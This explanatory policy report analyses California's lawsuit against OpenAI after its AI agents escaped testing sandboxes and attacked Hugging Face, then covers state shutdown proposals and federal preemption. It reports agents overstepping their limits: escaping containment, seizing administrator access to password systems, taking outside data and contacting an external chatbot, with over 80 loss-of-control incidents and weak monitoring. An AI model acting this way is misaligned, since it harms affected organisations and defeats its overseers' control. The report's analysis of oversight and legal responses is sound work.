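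OpenAI may have had warnings before the attack. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued the company on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises the lawsuit's timeline, much of which comes from reports by OpenAI and METR. LASST alleges that agents had reached the internet by 26 May and took control of an internal software tool on 26 June, and that OpenAI took the compromised system offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. If this is right, someone at OpenAI knew before the attack that the system had a problem, though not necessarily that agents had already reached the internet.

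### What California alleges

California Attorney General Bonta argues in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and often behaved unpredictably. Yet he says it removed the protections it builds into public versions and tested the models in a sandbox with known weaknesses, while assuring the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. He blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

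He also presents the attack as one of many incidents. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By the time he sued, it had publicly reported 27 such incidents, about a third of the total. International Business Times UK points out that these incidents were not all successful attacks. Some may have done no harm outside the company.

*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes some of the more serious cases in the complaint. Agents took data from Australian government websites, and earlier incidents involved the RubyGems code repository and the Wikimedia Foundation. Agents also gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores the company's passwords and keys. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems,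 and the state says some of those agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

An episode on 20 September may help the state's case most, because OpenAI had strengthened its security by then. According to Bonta, an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes but didn't stop the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. Detecting an escape quickly is of limited use if the agent can carry on for two hours, though OpenAI could reply that detection had improved a great deal since July, when it took days and another company's warning.

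### The dispute over information

Bonta had opened a formal investigation by early September, and he served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He now accuses the company of thwarting the investigation. He says that it responded to his subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders, and that it refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

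OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to. Companies often negotiate over what a subpoena covers, so an incomplete first response doesn't prove obstruction. Bonta also sued only about seven weeks after serving this one. Still, OpenAI had told the state about far more incidents than it had told the public. SB 53's narrow reporting duty probably did not cover most of them, so the attorney general had to investigate to learn even the total number. The lawsuit gives him a stronger way to get the remaining information, because a judge can order OpenAI to hand over evidence.

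### Why the state used general law

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of California's Civil Code, which concerns public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53, but Bonta could still rely on a breach of that act in his unfair-competition claim. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a practice can be unlawful because it violates another statute.

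Press accounts do not settle this, but they suggest that SB 53 is at most a minor part of the case. Stanciuc does not mention the act, and neither does Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, which describes the legal claims in some detail. The penalties also suggest this, since Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation and SB 53 allows up to $1 million.

LASST also uses the Unfair Competition Law, to allege that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime statute. That statute forbids knowingly accessing a computer system, or causing someone to access it, without permission. In case OpenAI argues that the agents did this on their own, LASST cites a Civil Code section, in force since January 2026, that stops a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely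 without merit".

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. He can sue more easily than LASST because the Unfair Competition Law authorises the attorney general to sue on the public's behalf. LASST has to show that it was itself harmed, and it points to dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the attack.

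Bonta probably had several reasons for choosing general law. The attack on Hugging Face apparently fell below SB 53's threshold for a reportable incident. The act's ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, while the Unfair Competition Law can apply to a misleading claim about almost any part of a business. The general laws also let Bonta ask for both a change in how OpenAI tests its models and a fine.

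Bonta's office had prepared for this approach in early 2025, when it advised companies that existing laws applied to AI and described the Unfair Competition Law as broad enough for "new, creative, and cutting-edge forms" of misconduct, according to Orrick's *State Attorneys General on Applying Existing State Laws to AI* (2025). Because the law is so broad, a company can't tell in advance exactly what a judge will consider unfair. Hochul objected to New York's ban on unreasonably risky models on similar grounds before she had it removed.

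The laws Bonta is using fit poorly with both explanations of the division of labour. California had these powers long before Anthropic published the first company framework, so the state did not have to wait for frontier legislation before it could go to court. Nor did developers write these laws. Until July, Bonta probably lacked an incident serious enough to justify a case, with a company that admitted its agents were responsible.

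### Holding OpenAI to its own promises

Bonta's deception claim is based on OpenAI's statements to users and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in environments secure enough to prevent escapes. He alleges that these statements were misleading and that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If he proves this, the court can compare what the company promised with what it did, without having to decide how secure a sandbox ought to be.

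Suppose two developers run the same dangerous test in the same weak sandbox, but one has promised customers that no agent can get out, while the other has said nothing about its testing. Only the first has made a misleading promise about containment, so the state would be enforcing a standard that developer chose, as the ratification view predicts. The second could avoid this part of the case by staying silent. SB 53 doesn't allow large developers to stay completely silent, but they can still be vague.

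The court, however, would ultimately decide what OpenAI's words meant. OpenAI answered the Midas Project in February by saying that it had meant something narrower than its framework seemed to promise. That defence would be weaker against a claim of misleading the public, because customers could rely only on the published words.

OpenAI also has a binding agreement on security with the state itself. Bonta cleared the company's restructuring in 2025 in return for it, according to a Politico report cited in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The agreement requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. The state therefore helped decide who must review OpenAI's models, but the review still takes place within the company.

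### Asking a court to judge the safeguards

The nuisance claim does not depend on what OpenAI promised. In California, a public nuisance is something that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of testing models unsafely. A judge would have to consider how likely an escape was, how much harm it could have caused, and what OpenAI could reasonably have done to prevent it. The state would then be setting a standard for frontier development through its courts.

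He may be seeking something similar with his unfair-competition claim. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him as accusing OpenAI of "deficient safety procedures" as well as misleading statements. A court could find those procedures unfair even if OpenAI had never described them.

OpenAI could contest the nuisance claim on its facts. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, which falls far short of harm to a whole community. Bonta answers that any product or service that relies on a computer system or an internet connection could be at risk next time. He may be right, but his case then depends heavily on harm that has not happened, the same difficulty legislators have faced with catastrophic risk since 2023.

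The court faces a harder question over tests run without the usual safeguards. Bonta criticises OpenAI for deliberately omitting or removing them, but a developer that wants to know what a model can do at its worst has a good reason to switch them off. The European code of practice gives outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards for much the same reason. A judge who banned such tests would make it harder to discover dangerous abilities before release. The stronger version of Bonta's argument is that a company that removes a model's safeguards needs to contain it much more securely.

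If the court ruled for the state on this point, its order could settle details that SB 53 leaves to developers. Bonta wants OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. An order might, for example, require OpenAI to stop a run automatically as soon as its monitors detect an escape. To weaken that rule, OpenAI would have to go back to court rather than rewrite its framework. But the order would bind only OpenAI, and it might not set the level of capability at which the company must stop developing a model.

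### Whether California singled OpenAI out

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said that since the attack the company had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for finding and disclosing misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also paused some of its training.

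Other companies appear to have the same problem. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that evaluators such as METR have told Congress many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain those models.

This helps OpenAI less against the deception claim, since a misleading statement is still misleading if competitors have the same weakness. It matters more for the nuisance claim, because the judge needs something to compare OpenAI's safeguards with. If the judge accepts the industry's usual practice as good enough, developers will in effect have set the standard. If the judge finds that practice inadequate, every other developer will have reason to worry, even though the order applies only to OpenAI.

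On 30 September, weeks before he sued OpenAI, Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and its closest rival, Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). He could reasonably start with the company whose agents carried out the best-documented attack. So far, though, only OpenAI has had to defend itself against California in court.

The federal inquiry is broader than California's lawsuit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, confirmed by 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny. The confirmation does not show that the Hugging Face attack prompted the inquiry or that the FTC plans to sue anyone. If the FTC did bring a case, it could set terms for several developers at once.

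Other states have concentrated on OpenAI. After the attack, a coalition of attorneys general demanded more transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Florida went further on 28 September, when it asked a court, as part of its existing lawsuit, to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. A temporary order of that kind could take effect long before a court decided California's case, and would give outsiders a role that SB 53 does not give them.

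### What OpenAI could have to pay

Bonta has named two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it is linked to. He wants $2,500 from each for every violation he proves. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000 (80 × $2,500). The total would be $400,000, about ten minutes of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue.

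The total depends on what the court counts. The table shows three possibilities. The last assumes, for illustration, that OpenAI misled a million customers.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Penalty for one defendant | Penalty for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss-of-control incident | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | About 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
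| Each customer misled | 1 million | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

The deception claim could therefore cost OpenAI more, because a company can mislead many more people than its agents can attack. But the state would have to prove that the statements were misleading, and the court would have to count each customer as a separate violation. Counting violations by incident would be simpler, but the penalty would be very small for a large developer.

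Bonta has also asked that OpenAI repay what people and organisations lost through its practices and give up the profits those practices brought in. Neither amount depends on the number of violations. The profits will be hard to calculate because OpenAI didn't sell the tests. The state would have to show how much the company earned by misleading customers, or saved by spending less on containment.

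The injunction, an order to change how OpenAI operates, is likely to matter more than the money. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report, describes the suit as an attempt to force such changes. After the attack, OpenAI promised more isolated sandboxes, restricted internet access, tighter control of model weights and more monitoring. A judge or a settlement could make those promises binding. OpenAI could then no longer abandon them, but it would still have written most of the rules. The state would be setting the rules itself only if the order required something OpenAI had not already offered, such as a maximum time between detecting an escape and stopping the run.

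## Who should set the standard next: California's November 2026 proposals and the White House accord

If California wins its case, the judge's order will bind only OpenAI. On 18 November 2026, two days after Bonta sued, Governor Newsom released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, an 85-page report recommending that the state write safety standards for the whole industry. The White House had taken the opposite approach in September, when President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that leaves the companies largely to supervise themselves.

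None of California's recommendations is law. They would reverse the arrangement in SB 53, under which each developer writes its own standard and the state holds the developer to it. But the report leaves the hardest question, how dangerous a model should be allowed to become, to whoever writes the standards later.

### What the report recommends

Newsom commissioned the report in an executive order that brought back parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024, including its "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). California's Government Operations Agency wrote it in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. The experts were Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich, Gillian Hadfield and Jason Goldman, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). None is listed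 as working for a frontier developer, though Goldman was an early product leader at Google and Twitter.

| Proposal | What the report settles | What it leaves for later | Nearest practice among developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline standards | The state sets them | Their content, including any limit on dangerous abilities | Companies' own frameworks |
| Licensed verifiers | Testing at every stage, with unredacted findings for the state | The tests, and who chooses and pays the verifier | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI |
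| Incident reports | 48 hours, or 24 if a catastrophe is imminent | The exact list of incidents | Voluntary disclosures, such as OpenAI's |
| Emergency shutdown | The grounds for an order, in words | Whether a particular model is dangerous enough | Pauses that companies chose themselves |
| Limits on using AI to build AI | A power to impose a cap | The size of the cap and when it applies | Anthropic's 14-day wait for new models |

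Only the reporting deadlines come with numbers, and the report contains no capability threshold for the other proposals.

Legislators had already considered and dropped several of these duties. In 2025 they took audits out of SB 53 and removed contractors from its whistleblower protections. According to CalMatters, the agency now wants mandatory verification and would extend the protections to contractors and former employees. The agency would also count companies that invest heavily in AI research as large, whatever their revenue. That would close the gap in SB 53 that lets a well-funded start-up with few customers escape the fines.

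The report covers only catastrophic risk, not automated discrimination, job loss or harm to children. Its coauthors told CalMatters, however, that a system of qualified auditors would make it easier to test models for other harms too. Three years after Anthropic's first policy, a state agency was drafting detailed safeguards, which had largely been the work of companies.

### Standards, and who turns them into tests

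The standards would cover safety, security and transparency from training through deployment. The governor's office says they would apply to all AI developers, but an Anadolu Agency account carried in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* mentions only major developers of advanced models. State officials would refer to national and international standards when writing California's. This is sensible, but many of those standards grew out of company practice, as the European code did, so officials could indirectly adopt the companies' choices.

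Licensed "independent verification organizations" would turn the standards into testing procedures and continuously assess developers, with enough access to their models to do so. They would give regulators their full findings, whereas Illinois lets a developer redact its audit report before the state sees it. California could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or lacked expertise. Developers would have to use a verifier, unlike under SB 813 and AB 1405.

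Under this arrangement, the verifiers would decide part of the standard themselves. Suppose the state forbids the release of a model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. One verifier might give the model a written exam, while another might watch novices attempt a harmless laboratory task with and without its help. The same model could pass one test and fail the other. If developers could pick their verifier, they would have a reason to pick the one with the easier test.

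The agency suggests that legislators consider having officials assign the work. But Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, notes in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) that the report leaves open who selects and pays the verifiers. That may matter as much as the standards.

The access itself would depart less from current practice. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of SB 53, says the report calls for mandatory embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that Anthropic already had some and that OpenAI was allowing "at least some form" of them.

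### Two days to report an incident

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the agency would cut this to 48 hours. New York allows 72 hours, so California's new deadline would be stricter, but not radically so. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, also lists a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger among the proposals, which is close to what SB 53 already requires.

The wider definition of an incident would probably matter more. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that developers would have to disclose loss-of-control events like the attack on Hugging Face, which apparently fell outside SB 53. With a broad definition, the state could have learned about dozens of OpenAI's other incidents without an investigation. Bullock liked the proposal on a first reading but warned that a lot depends on the eventual bill's wording.

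If the 48-hour clock starts only when a company discovers an incident, as it does for Europe's deadlines, the state could still learn of the incident late.

### Ordering a model to stop

The shutdown proposal would first require developers to prepare procedures for stopping a model and show that they work. Al Bayan reports that these would include halting training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access, in coordination with cloud providers. Independent technical bodies would then test the procedures regularly to check that a model could not resist being switched off or copy itself to other servers.

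The state could then order a shutdown if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control. The developer would have the first chance to contain the problem, and the state would step in only if the developer could not or would not act. The order would take effect immediately. The developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction, but would have to obey in the meantime.

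Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards and update its safety guidance.

SB 1047 would also have required a shutdown capability, but it let each developer set the conditions for using it. Under the new proposal, a public official would decide when to use it, a power no developer has voluntarily given a state. The companies' pauses in 2026 show that they can stop work, but the companies chose the timing themselves.

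A week-long order to switch off all the products of a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would cost the company about $380 million in sales, or 380 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. A mistaken order could do a lot of damage, which is a good argument for fast court review and for stopping one model or training run rather than a whole business.

It is less clear how often such an order would arrive in time. California could not have stopped the July attack, because neither the state nor OpenAI knew about it at the time. OpenAI detected the September escape quickly, but an official would still have had only about two hours to assess the evidence. The duty to prepare and test shutdown procedures could therefore prevent more harm than the order. The order would be most useful against a slower danger that a company knew about and refused to deal with. The agency also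 concedes that a model already running on independent outside servers would be hard to shut down.

### Limits on AI that builds AI

The last proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the state could cap this work if it created a material risk of catastrophe.

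Bullock was surprised to find, on page six, what he took to be a ban on recursive self-improvement. But *Newsom*, a campaign page by AI Special Session, quotes a milder passage on automated research: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." Bullock's reading and the quotation could both be accurate, because the state could forbid a model from building its successor with no human involvement and still allow heavily automated research under human direction. The campaign wants a cap now, arguing that it may be too late once the danger is clear.

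Officials waiting for a "material risk of catastrophe" would have no agreed way to measure it. Anthropic has repeatedly revised its own threshold for automated research because it is hard to apply. The disclosures about computing power could give officials some evidence, though a company might greatly speed up its research without using much more computing power.

Anthropic already has a simpler rule. When it trains a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using that model for research on future ones, except for safety work. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. That is roughly four to six times as long as his company's own wait, and the length largely determines the rule's effect. If a company trained such a model every three months, a 14-day wait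 would leave it about 11 weeks to use each model for this research before the next was ready, while a 90-day wait would leave it almost no time.

### From recommendations to bills

Newsom wanted the legislature to act before he left office. He said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and hoped it would pass within 30 days, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. He thought waiting for the next administration would delay action by five or six months, KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) reported.

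Newsom had little time. The previous legislature's session had ended on 30 November and its unfinished bills had lapsed, so any legislation had to start again. The new legislature was due to meet on 7 December, but only for about two hours to organise itself, before a recess until 4 January 2027, the day Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, takes office. Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, told KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026) that a special session in December was unlikely.

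On 1 December Newsom said he would sign another executive order the following week. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that the order would let agencies begin the administrative work for laws he expected to pass within months. An order could prepare staff and procedures, but the legislature would have to grant the powers.

He also said that four lawmakers, whom he did not name, had drafted bills based on the report. CalMatters mentions two proposals that may be among those bills. Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations.

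Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on". He promised to move quickly in January on standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". He didn't mention limits on AI that builds AI, the newest of the proposals, but he left open going further "where the evidence says we need to".

### Supporters, critics and companies

The governor's office published a page of praise for the report. The page is one-sided, but it shows what specialists valued. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, liked the combination of government-written minimum standards and independent compliance checks. It wanted verifiers to focus first on steps towards recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz, who often criticises AI policy, called the report "excellent".

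Anthropic was more guarded. Tino Cuéllar, its chief global affairs officer, was encouraged that the report advanced the discussion of independent evaluation, and said the company would keep working with leaders in California and elsewhere. CalMatters quotes nothing from him in favour of the shutdown power. In 2025, before he spoke for Anthropic, Cuéllar had helped to lead the working group whose recommendations shaped SB 53. His two roles show how few people design these rules, though they don't discredit his work then or his comments now.

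OpenAI's request in August to extend SB 53 suggests that it accepted at least some of the wider coverage, but not that it would accept a state order to switch off its models.

The sharpest objections were to Amodei's proposals for Congress, but they also apply to California's. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei had thought a lot about how to control AI but not about how to control the officials who would hold the kill switch. He also argued that established companies can afford large legal teams and would end up writing the rules to keep others out. Court review and the least-restrictive-measure rule partly address his first complaint. His second is close to the ratification view, and how well California's proposals address it will depend on who writes the standards.

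### The White House accord

Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an external auditor and set up a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. He later named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

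These three commitments concern who oversees a company's decisions and don't themselves limit how dangerous a model may be. A board committee is part of the company it oversees. An outside auditor is more independent, but companies can leave the accord at any time, whereas the law requires large developers in Illinois to be audited from 2028.

The accord resembles the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House announced in July 2023 more than it resembles any law passed since. In both cases, the White House brought leading companies together and left them to decide the details. Federal officials knew far more about the danger in 2026 than in 2023 but chose much the same method, so the accord does not support the view that states take over once they have learned enough.

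The federal government had a standard of some kind. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but decided not to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it contains a capability threshold or whether a company has failed to meet one.

### Federal attempts to displace state laws

Federal law could preempt, or override, California's plans even if the legislature passed them. In 2025 Trump's supporters in Congress put a moratorium on state AI regulation into his "big, beautiful" spending package, as GovTech reported, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

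Trump then signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, in December 2025. It set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from the states that had them. The order could not repeal a state law, because only Congress or a court can displace one.

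The order also directed two of Trump's advisers to draft a bill preempting state AI laws that conflicted with his policy, but sparing otherwise lawful protections for children. Such a bill would let states keep regulating one kind of present harm but take catastrophic risk away from them. California would probably keep much of Adam's Law, while SB 53 would be in danger.

Congress had not enacted a general preemption law or a frontier safety law by the time Newsom presented his plan. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill still unfinished when that Congress ends in early January. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will then be a member of the House and has promised to introduce AI safety legislation.

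Large developers also want federal rules. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). In 2024, one of its arguments against SB 1047 was that regulation should be federal. It is reasonable for companies to want one national law instead of several different ones, but by mandatory rules they may mean anything from Amodei's waiting period to a federal copy of SB 53.

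Newsom asked Congress and Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling" (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). If Congress required developers to report incidents within 72 hours, California could still require reports within 48 hours if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

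### If California's standards survive

If the legislature passes the recommendations in 2027, Becerra signs them and they survive any court challenge, a state body would write the baseline standards and verifiers would check that developers meet them. A developer could no longer lower its safeguards below that baseline by editing its own framework. This would be the strongest evidence yet for the temporary-phase view, at least in California. The Carnegie Endowment counts California and the federal government as the only two American jurisdictions with so much power over frontier developers.

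The first set of standards would still need close reading, because a state standard that only required each developer to set a capability threshold and respect it would let the companies choose the thresholds.

The bills may also get weaker along the way, as SB 1047, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all did. If legislators keep the 48-hour deadline but drop the binding standards and the shutdown order, the ratification view will have predicted the result better. The Hugging Face attack gives supporters of the stronger version an argument they did not have in 2024 or 2025, but no similar bill has been tested against organised opposition since the attack.

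### If a federal law makes company practice the ceiling

In the other outcome, Congress enacts something close to SB 53 and bars states from requiring more. Each developer would still write its own thresholds. The federal law would block California's proposals and could also override Illinois's audit requirement and the stricter parts of New York's law. The ratification view would then be right about more than the first wave of laws, because states could no longer go beyond it.

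Such a law would also be hard to correct. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that state legislatures pass hundreds of substantial bills a year and can revise a law fairly easily, whereas updating a federal law can take years even when there is general agreement. The group therefore argues that any federal law must let an agency change which developers the law covers, what their frameworks contain and which incidents they report. It also notes that SB 53 has no provision for responding to an emergency, so a federal copy would have none either.

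But preemption can also work against the companies. Congress could forbid state rules and give a federal agency the power to set capability limits, order shutdowns and block releases. California and the developers would then both lose their roles, and the temporary-phase view would hold for the whole country.
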